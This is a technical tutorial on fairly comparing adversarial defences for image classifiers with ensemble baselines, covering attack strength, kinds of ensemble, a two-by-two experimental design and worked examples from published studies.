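# Comparing adversarial defences with ensembles: when an ensemble baseline is unfair and how to report it

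## What a robustness table measures and what counts as an ensemble

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep answering correctly when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns images. An attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original image correctly gets the altered one wrong. Researchers compare defences in tables with one row per model and columns for accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack.

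In an invented robustness table, a single network trained with a new defence classifies 52% of attacked images correctly. An ensemble of five networks, trained separately with an older method and combined by averaging their outputs, gets 55%. The older method could still be the weaker of the two, because the ensemble runs five networks for every image where the defence runs one, and the attack used to measure the 55% may work better against a single network than against an average of five. Interpreting the table therefore requires knowing what its numbers measure and what kind of ensemble it includes.

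### Accuracy under attack

Let f be a classifier that gives each class c a score and picks the class with the highest. For an input x with correct label y, an adversarial example is an altered input x + δ such that

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The number ε limits the size of the perturbation, and the norm p determines how that size is measured. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel value separately; in the ℓ2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used public leaderboard, sets ε to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8.

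Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it would classify correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss some adversarial examples, so the published figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a poor attack makes that bound loose. Two rows of a robustness table are comparable only if their bounds are about equally tight.

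A robust accuracy figure also applies to only one value of ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plotted robust accuracy against perturbation size and found that the curves of different models cross. When they moved ε away from the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, the rank of 17 defences shifted by at least five places. A defence that leads by three points at ε = 8/255 may not lead at 4/255.

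### The attacks behind the number

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. Ordinary training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss L. PGD holds the weights θ fixed and changes the image to raise it:

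$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction that increases the loss. The ℓ∞ version of the attack uses only the gradient's sign and takes a step of size α. The projection Π then brings the image back to within ε of the original. The attack repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps, often from several random starting points.

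PGD can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. Multiplying all of a network's logits (its scores before normalisation) by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that it rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to the attack even though the adversarial examples still exist.

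Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such failures without hand-tuning. It consists of four fixed attacks:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- targeted APGD-DLR, which uses the same scheme with a loss that rescaling the logits does not affect, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn;
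- targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds. The variety of attacks matters a good deal, since one CIFAR-10 defence in the evaluation kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD-CE but 0% against targeted APGD-DLR. For all but one of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten points.

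AutoAttack is still fairly reliable for ordinary single networks. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), a combination of 17 attacks lowered AutoAttack's figures for top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences by less than one point. Scionis and colleagues report that RobustBench still ranks defences by AutoAttack, but they object that AutoAttack gives users no way to tell how far its estimate is from the worst case.

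A transfer attack does not use the target's gradients. The attacker builds adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, and tries them on the target. This works because many examples that fool one network also fool another. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share ranges from a few percent to almost all, depending on the models and the data. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 64% under transfer attacks and 46% under white-box PGD, so a table that mixed the two could rank a weaker defence above a stronger one.

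An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they tested, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had done their own adaptive evaluations. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because the attack must be tuned to each defence. Croce and Hein likewise offer AutoAttack as a minimum test.

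### Adversarial training

The single network in such a table has most often gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training uses PGD to find perturbations that raise the current network's loss (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images (the outer minimum). It trains one network and runs only that network at test time, so it is a single-model defence. It remains robust in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly with model size and loses some accuracy on clean images, and its robustness does not carry over to kinds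 of perturbation not used in training.

### Ensembles of attacks and ensembles of models

The literature uses "ensemble" for several unrelated things. AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks run against one model. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses the word for a group of surrogate models, which the attacker fools all at once in the hope that the result will transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) also attacks several models together, by merging their logits. *CARE* (2024) uses both senses, with separate names for an ensemble of attack methods and a transfer attack built on an ensemble. "Ensemble adversarial training", despite its name, produces a single network, trained on adversarial examples from several models.

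The caption "evaluated with an ensemble" may describe a single network tested with AutoAttack, which is an ensemble of attacks. From here on, "ensemble" means a set of models, called members, whose outputs are combined into one prediction.

### How members combine

Let an ensemble have k members, and let member i give class c the logit $z_i(x)_c$ and the probability $p_i(x)_c$. The common combination rules are:

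- averaged probabilities: $\arg\max_c \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i(x)_c$;
- averaged logits: $\arg\max_c \frac{1}{k}\sum_i z_i(x)_c$ (summing them gives the same answer);
- majority vote: each member names its top class, and the class with the most votes wins;
- random selection: draw one member, member i with probability $\alpha_i$, and return its answer.

The rules can give different answers for the same networks on the same image. Suppose an ensemble has three members and there are two classes. Two members give the correct class a logit margin of 1.2, or a probability of 0.77. The third favours the wrong class by a margin of 5, which leaves the correct class a probability of 0.007. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct class 0.51, so the ensemble is right. Averaging the logits gives it a margin of (1.2 + 1.2 − 5)/3 = −0.87, so the ensemble is wrong. A majority vote picks the correct class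 two to one, and choosing a member at random with equal chances is right two times in three.

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, ran into this problem with real networks. They summed the logits of three CIFAR-10 models trained with three variants of adversarial training (TRADES, MART and plain PGD training) and got 51.9% robust accuracy, less than the best member alone (54.86%). On the images that fooled the sum, the TRADES and MART networks were still right about two-thirds of the time, but the PGD-trained network, whose accuracy had fallen to 48.8%, outweighed them. A majority vote over the same three models reached about 57%. However, a vote has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the team had to devise new attacks, and the reliability of the 57% depends on how strong those attacks are.

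The choice of averaging rule sometimes matters less. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) tested a four-member ensemble whose accuracy under the paper's strongest attacks was 49.7% with averaged probabilities and 48.7% with averaged logits.

Random selection stands somewhat apart, because the model may answer differently each time it sees the same image. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, therefore score each image by its expected accuracy,

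$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, \mathbb{1}\{\text{member } i \text{ classifies } x \text{ correctly}\},$$

and count a perturbation as adversarial as soon as it lowers this sum. An attack that fools one of two equally likely members has half succeeded. With an averaged ensemble, the same attack either flips the prediction or achieves nothing.

### Independent and jointly trained ensembles

The members of an independent ensemble are trained separately and usually differ only in their random seed, while those of a jointly trained ensemble are trained together on a shared objective. A table entry such as "2 × adversarially trained network" could describe either kind, and Grefenstette and colleagues show how much the two can differ in robustness. They trained the following models on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with 500 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

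| Model | Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One network | ordinary | 4% |
| Two networks, averaged | ordinary | 2% |
| One network | adversarial | 44% |
| One wider network, about twice the parameters | adversarial | 47% |
| Two networks, averaged | adversarial, each separately | 47% |
| Two networks, averaged | adversarial, both as one model | 52% |

Averaging two undefended networks gained nothing, while averaging two separately defended ones gained three points, the same as widening a single network to a similar size. The best pair was trained jointly, with PGD attacking the averaged prediction and every update adjusting both networks to resist it. These are small experiments from 2018, before AutoAttack, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. But they show that joint training is itself a defence, and that a table row for a jointly trained pair measures something different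 from a row for independent copies.

The members of a jointly trained ensemble may not be much use on their own, either. In the four-member version, individual members had clean accuracies between 49.0% and 79.1%, while the ensemble reached 87.6%. The ensemble behaves more like one network with four branches than four separate classifiers. Independent members are complete models, and combining them tends to improve accuracy only modestly. Devvrit and colleagues found that combining three models trained with the same method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.08% to 56.4% for TRADES and from 54.86% to 55.7% for MART.

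Some methods are harder to classify as independent or jointly trained. *Learning from Peers* (2025) separates ensembles whose members share one optimiser, such as ADP, GAL and TRS, from those whose members each have their own, such as DVERGE. But DVERGE is not an independent ensemble, because its training deliberately makes the members' weaknesses differ. A workable test is to count an ensemble as jointly trained if any member would have come out differently had it been trained without the others.

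### Borderline cases

Several techniques are like ensembles in some ways and like single models in others. Most of the confusion goes away if a table reports the number of networks trained, the number stored and the number run for each input.

| Technique | Trained | Stored | Run per input | List it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | single model |
| Ensemble adversarial training | several | 1 | 1 | single model |
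| Snapshots of one training run | 1 | k | k | ensemble |
| Randomised ensemble | k | k | 1 | ensemble |
| k heads on one backbone | 1 | 1, plus small heads | about 1 | single model with k heads |
| Repeated passes over altered inputs | 1 | 1 | 1, k times | single model with k passes |
| Boosted trees | many trees, in sequence | all | all | single model, with its tree count |

Weight averaging merges several sets of weights, often from different moments of the same training run, into one network before test time. The result is a single model because there are no separate outputs to combine, but if the weights came from five separate runs, the table should show this. A snapshot ensemble keeps k versions of the network from one training run and averages their predictions. It is an ensemble at test time but uses only one network's training compute, and its members are likely to resemble each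 other more than independently trained networks do.

In a model with several heads on one backbone, a shared network computes the features and k small output layers each make a prediction. This formally meets the definition of an ensemble, but it fits better with the single models because an attacker who corrupts the shared features corrupts every head's input, and the model uses about as much compute as one network.

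A defence that uses repeated passes runs one network on many noisy or otherwise altered copies of the input and pools the answers. Some papers call this a "self-ensemble". Randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to obtain a guarantee in the ℓ2 norm, works this way too. There is only one set of weights to train and attack, but a hundred passes take a hundred times as much compute as one, and readers can't see this from a table row labelled only "single model".

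Boosting fits each new decision tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, and the prediction is the sum over all the trees. Statisticians have always called this an ensemble, and it is one by the three counts. But no single tree is meant to classify alone, so there is no "one member" row to report, and the whole sum is the natural unit of comparison. A tree's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and high robust accuracy under PGD is no evidence that the trees are robust.

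## Decide what the comparison should show and choose the rows

Whether an ensemble is a fair reference can depend on the claim, even if the numbers in the table stay the same. Authors should therefore decide what they want to claim before they choose the rows.

### Three claims and their references

The most common claim is that a training method makes a network more robust. The fair reference is the same network without the method, trained on the same data for the same time and tested under the same attack. If the claim is an improvement on adversarial training, the reference is the same network with ordinary adversarial training. An ensemble of five networks is a poor reference for such claims because it differs from the defended network in both the method and the number of networks, and either could explain a gap in the scores. For methods designed for ensembles, such as joint training,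 the reference is an ensemble of the same size whose members were trained separately.

Authors may instead claim that their system is the best use of a fixed budget. Any system that fits the budget is then a fair reference, whether it is an ensemble, one larger network or one network that runs many times on noisy copies of the input. The authors have to say which resource they hold fixed, since five small networks can have as many parameters in total as one large network but take a different amount of time to train. Grefenstette and colleagues, for example, ask whether a defender can gain robustness by using more computation, and they give self-driving cars as an application where the extra computation might be worthwhile.

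The most ambitious claim is that a system is the most robust one known. Every system is then a fair comparison, provided that the table states how much compute it uses. Authors who make this claim can report that a stronger ensemble uses five times as much compute as their system, but they can't leave it out for that reason.

In the invented table from earlier, one network with a new defence scores 52% and five networks with an older method score 55%. If the attacks are adequate, the ensemble is the more robust system, and the new defence does not hold the record. We don't know which method is better on a budget of five networks, because nobody has tried five networks with the new defence. The table also doesn't show whether the new method is better than the old one, since it has no row for a single network trained with the old one. If that network would score 49%, the new defence is three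 points better and the ensemble leads only because it has five members, but if it would score 53%, the new defence is one point worse.

### The two-by-two design

Four rows are enough to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the number of networks. Let $A_{m,k}$ be the robust accuracy of an ensemble of $k$ networks trained with method $m$, where $m = 0$ is the reference method and $m = 1$ is the proposed defence.

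| | One network | N networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference method | $A_{0,1}$ | $A_{0,N}$ |
| Proposed defence | $A_{1,1}$ | $A_{1,N}$ |

The effect of the defence on one network is $A_{1,1} - A_{0,1}$, and the effect of ensembling the reference method is $A_{0,N} - A_{0,1}$. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of the defence changes when there are N networks:

$$(A_{1,N} - A_{0,N}) - (A_{1,1} - A_{0,1}).$$

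If the interaction is zero, the gains from the defence and from ensembling add up. A negative interaction means that the gains overlap, for instance because both methods correct errors on the same images. A positive interaction means that ensembling helps defended networks more than undefended ones.

The invented table compares only the two cells on a diagonal, $A_{1,1}$ and $A_{0,N}$. A little algebra shows what this comparison amounts to:

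$$A_{1,1} - A_{0,N} = (A_{1,1} - A_{0,1}) - (A_{0,N} - A_{0,1}).$$

The gap of minus three points is the effect of the defence minus the effect of ensembling. Those effects could be 3 and 6 points, or −1 and 2, and the two existing rows are not enough to determine which.

The fourth cell, $A_{1,N}$, matters to anyone who plans to deploy an ensemble, because the better method for one network may not be the better method for several. In the AutoAttack results of Devvrit and colleagues, for example, MART beat TRADES, another variant of adversarial training, by 0.8 points when each used one network, but TRADES led by 0.7 points when each used three, so the interaction is about −1.5 points. Gaps this small may be noise, but papers often rank defences by gaps of this size.

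For a new defence, ordinary adversarial training usually makes a more informative top row than no defence. An undefended network scores close to zero under a good attack, and so does an average of several undefended networks. With both top-row cells near zero, the interaction is little more than $A_{1,N} - A_{1,1}$, the gain from ensembling the defended network. That gain is worth knowing, but it does not show whether the new defence combines better with ensembling than an older one does.

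### Two rows that authors often leave out

An ensemble of N copies of the proposed defence fills the cell $A_{1,N}$. If a paper compares one copy of its own method with five copies of a rival, adding this row would make the comparison even. This can take a lot of compute, but N doesn't have to be five. Two copies of each method give an estimate of the interaction, as long as N is the same in both rows.

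The other row is a single network with as many parameters as the whole ensemble. An ensemble of N networks has N times as many parameters as one of them, and larger networks tend to be more robust under adversarial training. If the single large network does as well as the ensemble, the gain comes with size, and there is no reason to credit it to combining predictions.

*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) shows how much such rows can change how readers interpret a result. Its method trains the members of an ensemble one after another, each on adversarial examples that fool the members already trained. All the models below were tested on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 are a small and a large version of a standard image network.

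| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training | 50.95% |
| Five ResNet-18s, trained together as one model | 51.73% |
| One ResNet-152, of similar total size | 52.32% |
| One ResNet-18, first member of the boosted ensemble | 51.92% |
| Five ResNet-18s, boosted | 54.42% |

Boosting gains 3.5 points over the single ResNet-18 and 2.1 over the larger network. The second figure is better for a claim about a fixed number of parameters. The first boosted member alone scores about one point more than the single ResNet-18, because the method also uses a new loss function that helps even a single network. The remaining four members add 2.5 points.

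The comparison still lacks a row for five ResNet-18s trained separately with the new loss and then averaged. That row would show how much of those 2.5 points comes from boosting and how much from having five networks. Without it, the results are much stronger evidence for the boosted ensemble as a system than for boosting as a way of training an ensemble.

### A worked case: Grefenstette and colleagues

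Grefenstette and colleagues' 2018 experiment includes nearly all the rows discussed so far. The base model was a wide residual network, an image network with layers widened by a chosen factor, here 10. The team trained every model on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 updates. For adversarial training, they attacked each batch with seven gradient steps at a limit of 8/255 and averaged the losses on the clean and attacked images. The larger single network had a width factor of 15, which gave it roughly as many parameters as two base networks.

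The differences between the 500-step PGD scores reported earlier are more useful here than the scores themselves, because we can answer a different question by comparing each pair of rows.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Change | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network → one adversarially trained | 4% → 44% | +40 | the defence |
| One plain network → two plain networks | 4% → 2% | −2 | ensembling, without the defence |
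| One adversarially trained → two, trained separately | 44% → 47% | +3 | ensembling, with the defence |
| One adversarially trained → one wider | 44% → 47% | +3 | size |
| One wider → two, trained separately | 47% → 47% | 0 | one network or two, at similar size |
| Two, trained separately → two, trained jointly | 47% → 52% | +5 | joint training |
| One wider → two, trained jointly | 47% → 52% | +5 | two joint networks or one, at similar size |

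If the table had included only the single adversarially trained network and the jointly trained pair, a reader would have seen an eight-point gap and probably attributed it to ensembling. The other rows show that three of those points come from the second network and five from joint training. Grefenstette and colleagues interpret their result the same way, crediting the adversarial training of the whole ensemble rather than ensembling itself.

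The first three comparisons use the four cells of a two-by-two design. The defence adds 40 points to the score of one network and 45 to that of a pair, so the interaction is five points. Two of those points come from the drop from 4% to 2% among the plain networks, where both scores are near zero, so the defended pair's three-point gain is more meaningful. The published scores are in whole points, and rounding alone could change any difference between two scores by almost one point.

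The tie between the wider network and the separately trained pair depends on the attack. When the team ran 500 steps of a simpler iterated gradient-sign attack, the pair scored 49% and the wider network 47%. PGD lowered the pair's score to 47%. The tie is better supported because the lower figure is the tighter bound, but a paper that used only the simpler attack would have reported a two-point advantage for ensembling.

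#### What joint training changes

Jointly trained members are individually weak on attacked images as well as clean ones. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked each member of their four-member ensemble separately, robust accuracies ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%, compared with 49.7% for the whole ensemble. The best member was no better than the single adversarially trained network, and the worst was far below it.

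Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, explain how members can end up this way. Separate training lowers the average of the members' losses, while joint training lowers the loss of their averaged output $\bar f$. The gap between the two quantities measures how much the members disagree:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f_i, y) - L(\bar f, y).$$

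Joint training can therefore lower its loss by making the members better or by making them more diverse. It can inflate diversity by shifting the members' outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the average. This diversity does not carry over from the training data to new data. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, an ensemble of five separately trained ResNet-18s classified 68.1% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 62.7% for five trained jointly. Joint training did worse with all eight network types tested.

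That result concerns clean accuracy, so it does not contradict the five-point gain in robust accuracy, but it does make it unsafe to assume that joint training helps. The 2022 boosting experiment gives another reason for caution, because its five jointly trained networks beat a single one by only 0.8 points and did worse than the larger network. The experiments differ in their networks, number of members and training details, so we cannot tell which of these made the gain smaller. A table that includes a jointly trained ensemble should show the same members, trained separately, in the next row.

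#### How far to trust the numbers

Grefenstette and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds and averaged the results. Their tables don't show the spread, so a reader can't check whether a three-point gap is larger than the usual difference between seeds.

The choice of training step can change the gap between two models. For the 500-step attacks, the team took each model at the step where it had scored best under a five-step attack on the test set. They also published 20-step PGD results for these steps and for the average of the last ten evaluations. The jointly trained pair scores 52% on both measures, while the wider network scores 47% at its chosen step and 44% over the last ten evaluations, so choosing the best step cuts the pair's lead from eight points to five. Choosing the step on separate validation images would at least have kept the test set out of the decision.

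The number of attack steps made the largest difference. Under 20-step PGD, the two plain networks together scored 38% at their chosen step and 30% over the last ten evaluations, while one plain network scored 9% and 1%. A table built on that attack would have shown ensembling alone as a defence worth 29 points. After 500 steps the pair scored 2%, below the single network. The pair's 20-step score was high because a short attack can make far less progress against an average of networks than against one. The adversarially trained models' scores hardly changed between 20 and 500 steps.

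All these attacks predate AutoAttack. The team devised a stronger attack but used it only on the jointly trained ensemble of four, which scored 49.7% under it, compared with 52% to 53% under 20-step PGD. If the jointly trained pair lost as much, its five-point lead over the wider network might shrink by about half, unless the wider network also scored lower.

### When a lopsided comparison is still useful

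Reviewers often have to judge a table that lacks some of these rows and compares a single defended network with an ensemble of an older method. This comparison is much more informative if the single network wins.

Suppose that ensembling does not lower the older method's score, so that $A_{0,N} \ge A_{0,1}$. If the single defended network beats the ensemble, then

$$A_{1,1} > A_{0,N} \ge A_{0,1},$$

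and the new defence must also beat a single network trained with the older method, even though the table has no row for it. The defence has passed a harder test than the one it needed to pass. If the single network loses, $A_{1,1}$ is below $A_{0,N}$ but could lie on either side of $A_{0,1}$, and the reviewer has learned little about the method.

Attack strength works in a similar way. Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing a new candidate with an established defence: attack the established one with the full number of queries and the candidate with a third as many. If the candidate already looks weaker, the tester can stop, because further queries can only lower its score. If the two are close, the tester has to continue. By the same logic, a single network's win over an ensemble stands if the network was attacked thoroughly and the ensemble weakly, because a better attack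 on the ensemble would only widen the gap.

A single network's loss to an ensemble can still be informative. In experiments by Devvrit and by Grefenstette, averaging separately trained copies of the same defended network added about one to three points. If a single network trails such an ensemble by 15 points, its method is probably weaker, because the number of members is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

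#### PubDef and two ensemble defences

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, compared a single network with two ensemble defences under transfer attacks. They assume the attacker can't see the target's weights, train a surrogate or send many queries, and so builds adversarial examples on publicly available models. Their defence, PubDef, trains one network on such examples, prepared in advance from a few public models. They tested each defence against 264 transfer attacks, made by combining 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, and scored it on the most effective one.

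The two rival ensembles, DVERGE and TRS, are designed to keep an adversarial example that fools one member from fooling the others. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made from the other members, and TRS penalises members whose gradients point the same way. The versions in the table below also use adversarial training. The single adversarially trained network is the most robust RobustBench model with PubDef's architecture.

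| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one network | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, one network | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| DVERGE ensemble | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| TRS ensemble | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% |
| PubDef, one network | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% |

The main evidence that PubDef is a better training method is the row for the adversarially trained network of the same architecture, which PubDef beats by almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100. PubDef also beats TRS, even though TRS uses several networks.

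The TRS ensemble also beat the single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100, by 39.1% to 32.8%. TRS uses adversarial training too, and adds more networks and a diversity penalty, so its six-point lead is not evidence against adversarial training as a method. On CIFAR-10, the single network led by two points.

Sitawarin and colleagues report one more CIFAR-10 figure in their appendix, 30.1% for TRS without adversarial training, which completes a two-by-two table. TRS adds 30 points to an undefended system but lowers an adversarially trained one by two, an interaction of −32 points. Adversarial training also contributes nearly everything that TRS contributes by itself. The four cells are not perfectly matched, because the single network came from a leaderboard and had its own training recipe, but that difference is unlikely to account for 32 points.

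#### When a win proves less than it seems

The argument for trusting a win over an ensemble holds only if the ensemble is at least as strong as one of its members alone, and a badly tuned ensemble may not be. DVERGE classified only 6.3% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, so its training had failed before any attack began. Sitawarin and colleagues note that DVERGE was designed for CIFAR-10 and is hard to train on other datasets. PubDef's lead of almost 49 points over DVERGE is therefore no evidence for PubDef. Clean accuracy is enough to detect a failure this complete, but detecting milder ones requires a row for a single member. Devvrit's sum of three defended networks showed no obvious sign of failure, yet it scored three points less than its best member.

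The ensemble also has to be the larger system, which the number of members alone does not establish. The appendix of Sitawarin and colleagues describes how DVERGE and TRS work but gives neither the number of members nor their size. PubDef used a WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million parameters. Researchers have often built ensembles of this kind from ResNet-20s, which have about 0.27 million parameters each, so eight of them would have less than a twentieth of PubDef's parameters in total. If the members were that small, PubDef was the larger system, and beating the ensembles was not a harder test. The comparison with the single adversarially trained network does not have this problem, because both networks use the same architecture.

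Finally, the attack must not favour the single network. PubDef was trained on PGD examples from four of the 24 public models in the CIFAR-10 test, while the rival defences were not. This overlap seems to matter little, since PubDef scored 90.3% against the attacks it had trained on and 88.6% against the worst of all 264. The type of attack matters a great deal. White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef to 0%, and a Square Attack with 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, where the single adversarially trained network scores 67.3%. Sitawarin and colleagues say they designed PubDef for transfer attacks and rely on other safeguards against the rest, so its 88.6% should not appear in a column of white-box scores.

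## Work out why the ensemble scores higher

The two-by-two design measures how much ensembling adds, but not why. Part of the gain can be real, because averaging can move the decision boundary further from the image and a vote can outweigh a member that an attack has fooled. Another part may come from how the members were trained, or from an attack that works poorly against several networks at once. The real part depends mostly on how much the members' weaknesses overlap.

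### How averaging moves the boundary

Define a member's margin on an image as its logit for the correct class minus its logit for the strongest wrong class. The member is right as long as its margin is positive. Close to the image, the margin is roughly a linear function of the perturbation δ:

$$m_i(x+\delta) \approx m + g_i \cdot \delta .$$

Let every member have the same margin m, the same strongest wrong class and a margin gradient $g_i$ of the same length G. Moving directly against this gradient lowers a member's margin fastest, by G for each unit of ℓ2 distance, so a single network's boundary lies at a distance of m/G.

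Now average the logits of N members, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between any two members' gradients. The average margin is still m, but its gradient $\bar g$ is shorter:

$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\big(N G^2 + N(N-1)\rho\, G^2\big) = G^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

Dividing m by this length gives the distance to the ensemble's boundary:

$$\frac{m}{\|\bar g\|} = \frac{m}{G}\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}} .$$

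Averaging partly cancels the parts of the gradients that the members don't share, so the attacker gains less from each step. The square root is the factor by which the distance grows.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| N → ∞ | no limit | 1.41 | 1.05 |

For any positive ρ, the factor can't exceed 1/√ρ. At ρ = 0.5, this limit is about 1.41 however many members the ensemble has, and three members already achieve about half of the possible increase.

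The derivation assumes the boundary is nearly flat. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the geometry of robustness, calls this linearisation a useful simplification and notes that adversarially trained networks have less curved boundaries than ordinary ones. The formula should therefore work better for defended networks.

It also applies only to ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the distance is the margin divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and perpendicular gradients don't always help. If one member uses only the left half of the image and another only the right half, their gradients are perpendicular, and averaging makes the ℓ2 distance to the boundary 1.41 times larger but leaves the ℓ∞ distance unchanged. If the gradients instead differ like random noise across all the pixels, the ℓ∞ factor is again close to √N.

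#### Why undefended ensembles stay near zero

Suppose an undefended network's decision boundary is 0.1 from a typical image, and the attacker's ℓ2 limit is 0.5. To move the boundary out to that limit, the ensemble would need to increase the distance fivefold, which takes 25 members at ρ = 0 and is impossible at ρ = 0.5.

Adversarial training moves many boundaries close to the limit of 0.50. Multiplying the distance to the boundary by 1.22 then moves it past the limit for images whose single-network boundary lies between 0.41 and 0.50. The gain in robust accuracy is the share of test images in that band, so averaging copies of a defended network can add a few points, while averaging undefended ones adds almost nothing.

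This also gives authors a rough check on an ensemble's score. They can measure ρ on test images, calculate the factor, and compare the ensemble's robust accuracy at ε with one member's at a perturbation size of ε divided by the factor. If the ensemble does much better than that, something other than averaging is probably responsible, such as joint training or a weak attack.

### How voting handles a transferred example

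A vote can help when the attacker has to fix the adversarial example in advance. Suppose an attacker builds an example on a surrogate and sends it to three voting members. Each is fooled independently with probability p, and fooled members agree on the wrong class. The majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 .$$

When members fail independently, majority voting makes the more likely outcome for a single member even more likely. If each of three members fails under the attack with probability p = 0.3, the vote fails with probability 0.216, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. At p = 0.6 the vote fails with probability 0.648, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 35.2%. Both effects grow with more members, and with five the failure rates become 0.163 and 0.683.

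If the same examples fool all three members, the vote fails as often as one member does. Real members fall between this case and full independence. If the members all fail or all succeed together on half of the examples and fail independently on the rest, the vote's failure rate at p = 0.3 is 0.258, and the gain from voting falls from 8.4 points to 4.2. None of this applies to a white-box attacker, who can search for a perturbation that fools two members together.

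A defender can also use differences between models without combining them. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies large collections of models that are almost equally accurate. When an attack breaks the model in use, the defender switches to another. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, more diverse collections of small decision trees kept higher accuracy under attack but revealed more about their training data. This protection, too, works against an example made before the switch.

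### What theory can guarantee

One guarantee holds for any networks. The cross-entropy loss is convex in both the averaged probabilities and the averaged logits, so the loss of the average $\bar f$ is never higher than the average of the members' losses. It follows that

$$\max_\delta L(\bar f(x+\delta),y) \;\le\; \max_\delta \frac1N\sum_i L(f_i(x+\delta),y) \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_i \max_\delta L(f_i(x+\delta),y).$$

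The ensemble's worst loss is at most the average of its members' worst losses. In the middle expression, the same perturbation is applied to every member, while on the right each member is attacked with its own worst perturbation. If one perturbation is worst for every member, the second inequality becomes an equality, and the ensemble gets no benefit from the differences between its members at that step.

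The guarantee is only that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the average loss of its members. The best member may still do better than the ensemble, and a lower loss can come with more errors.

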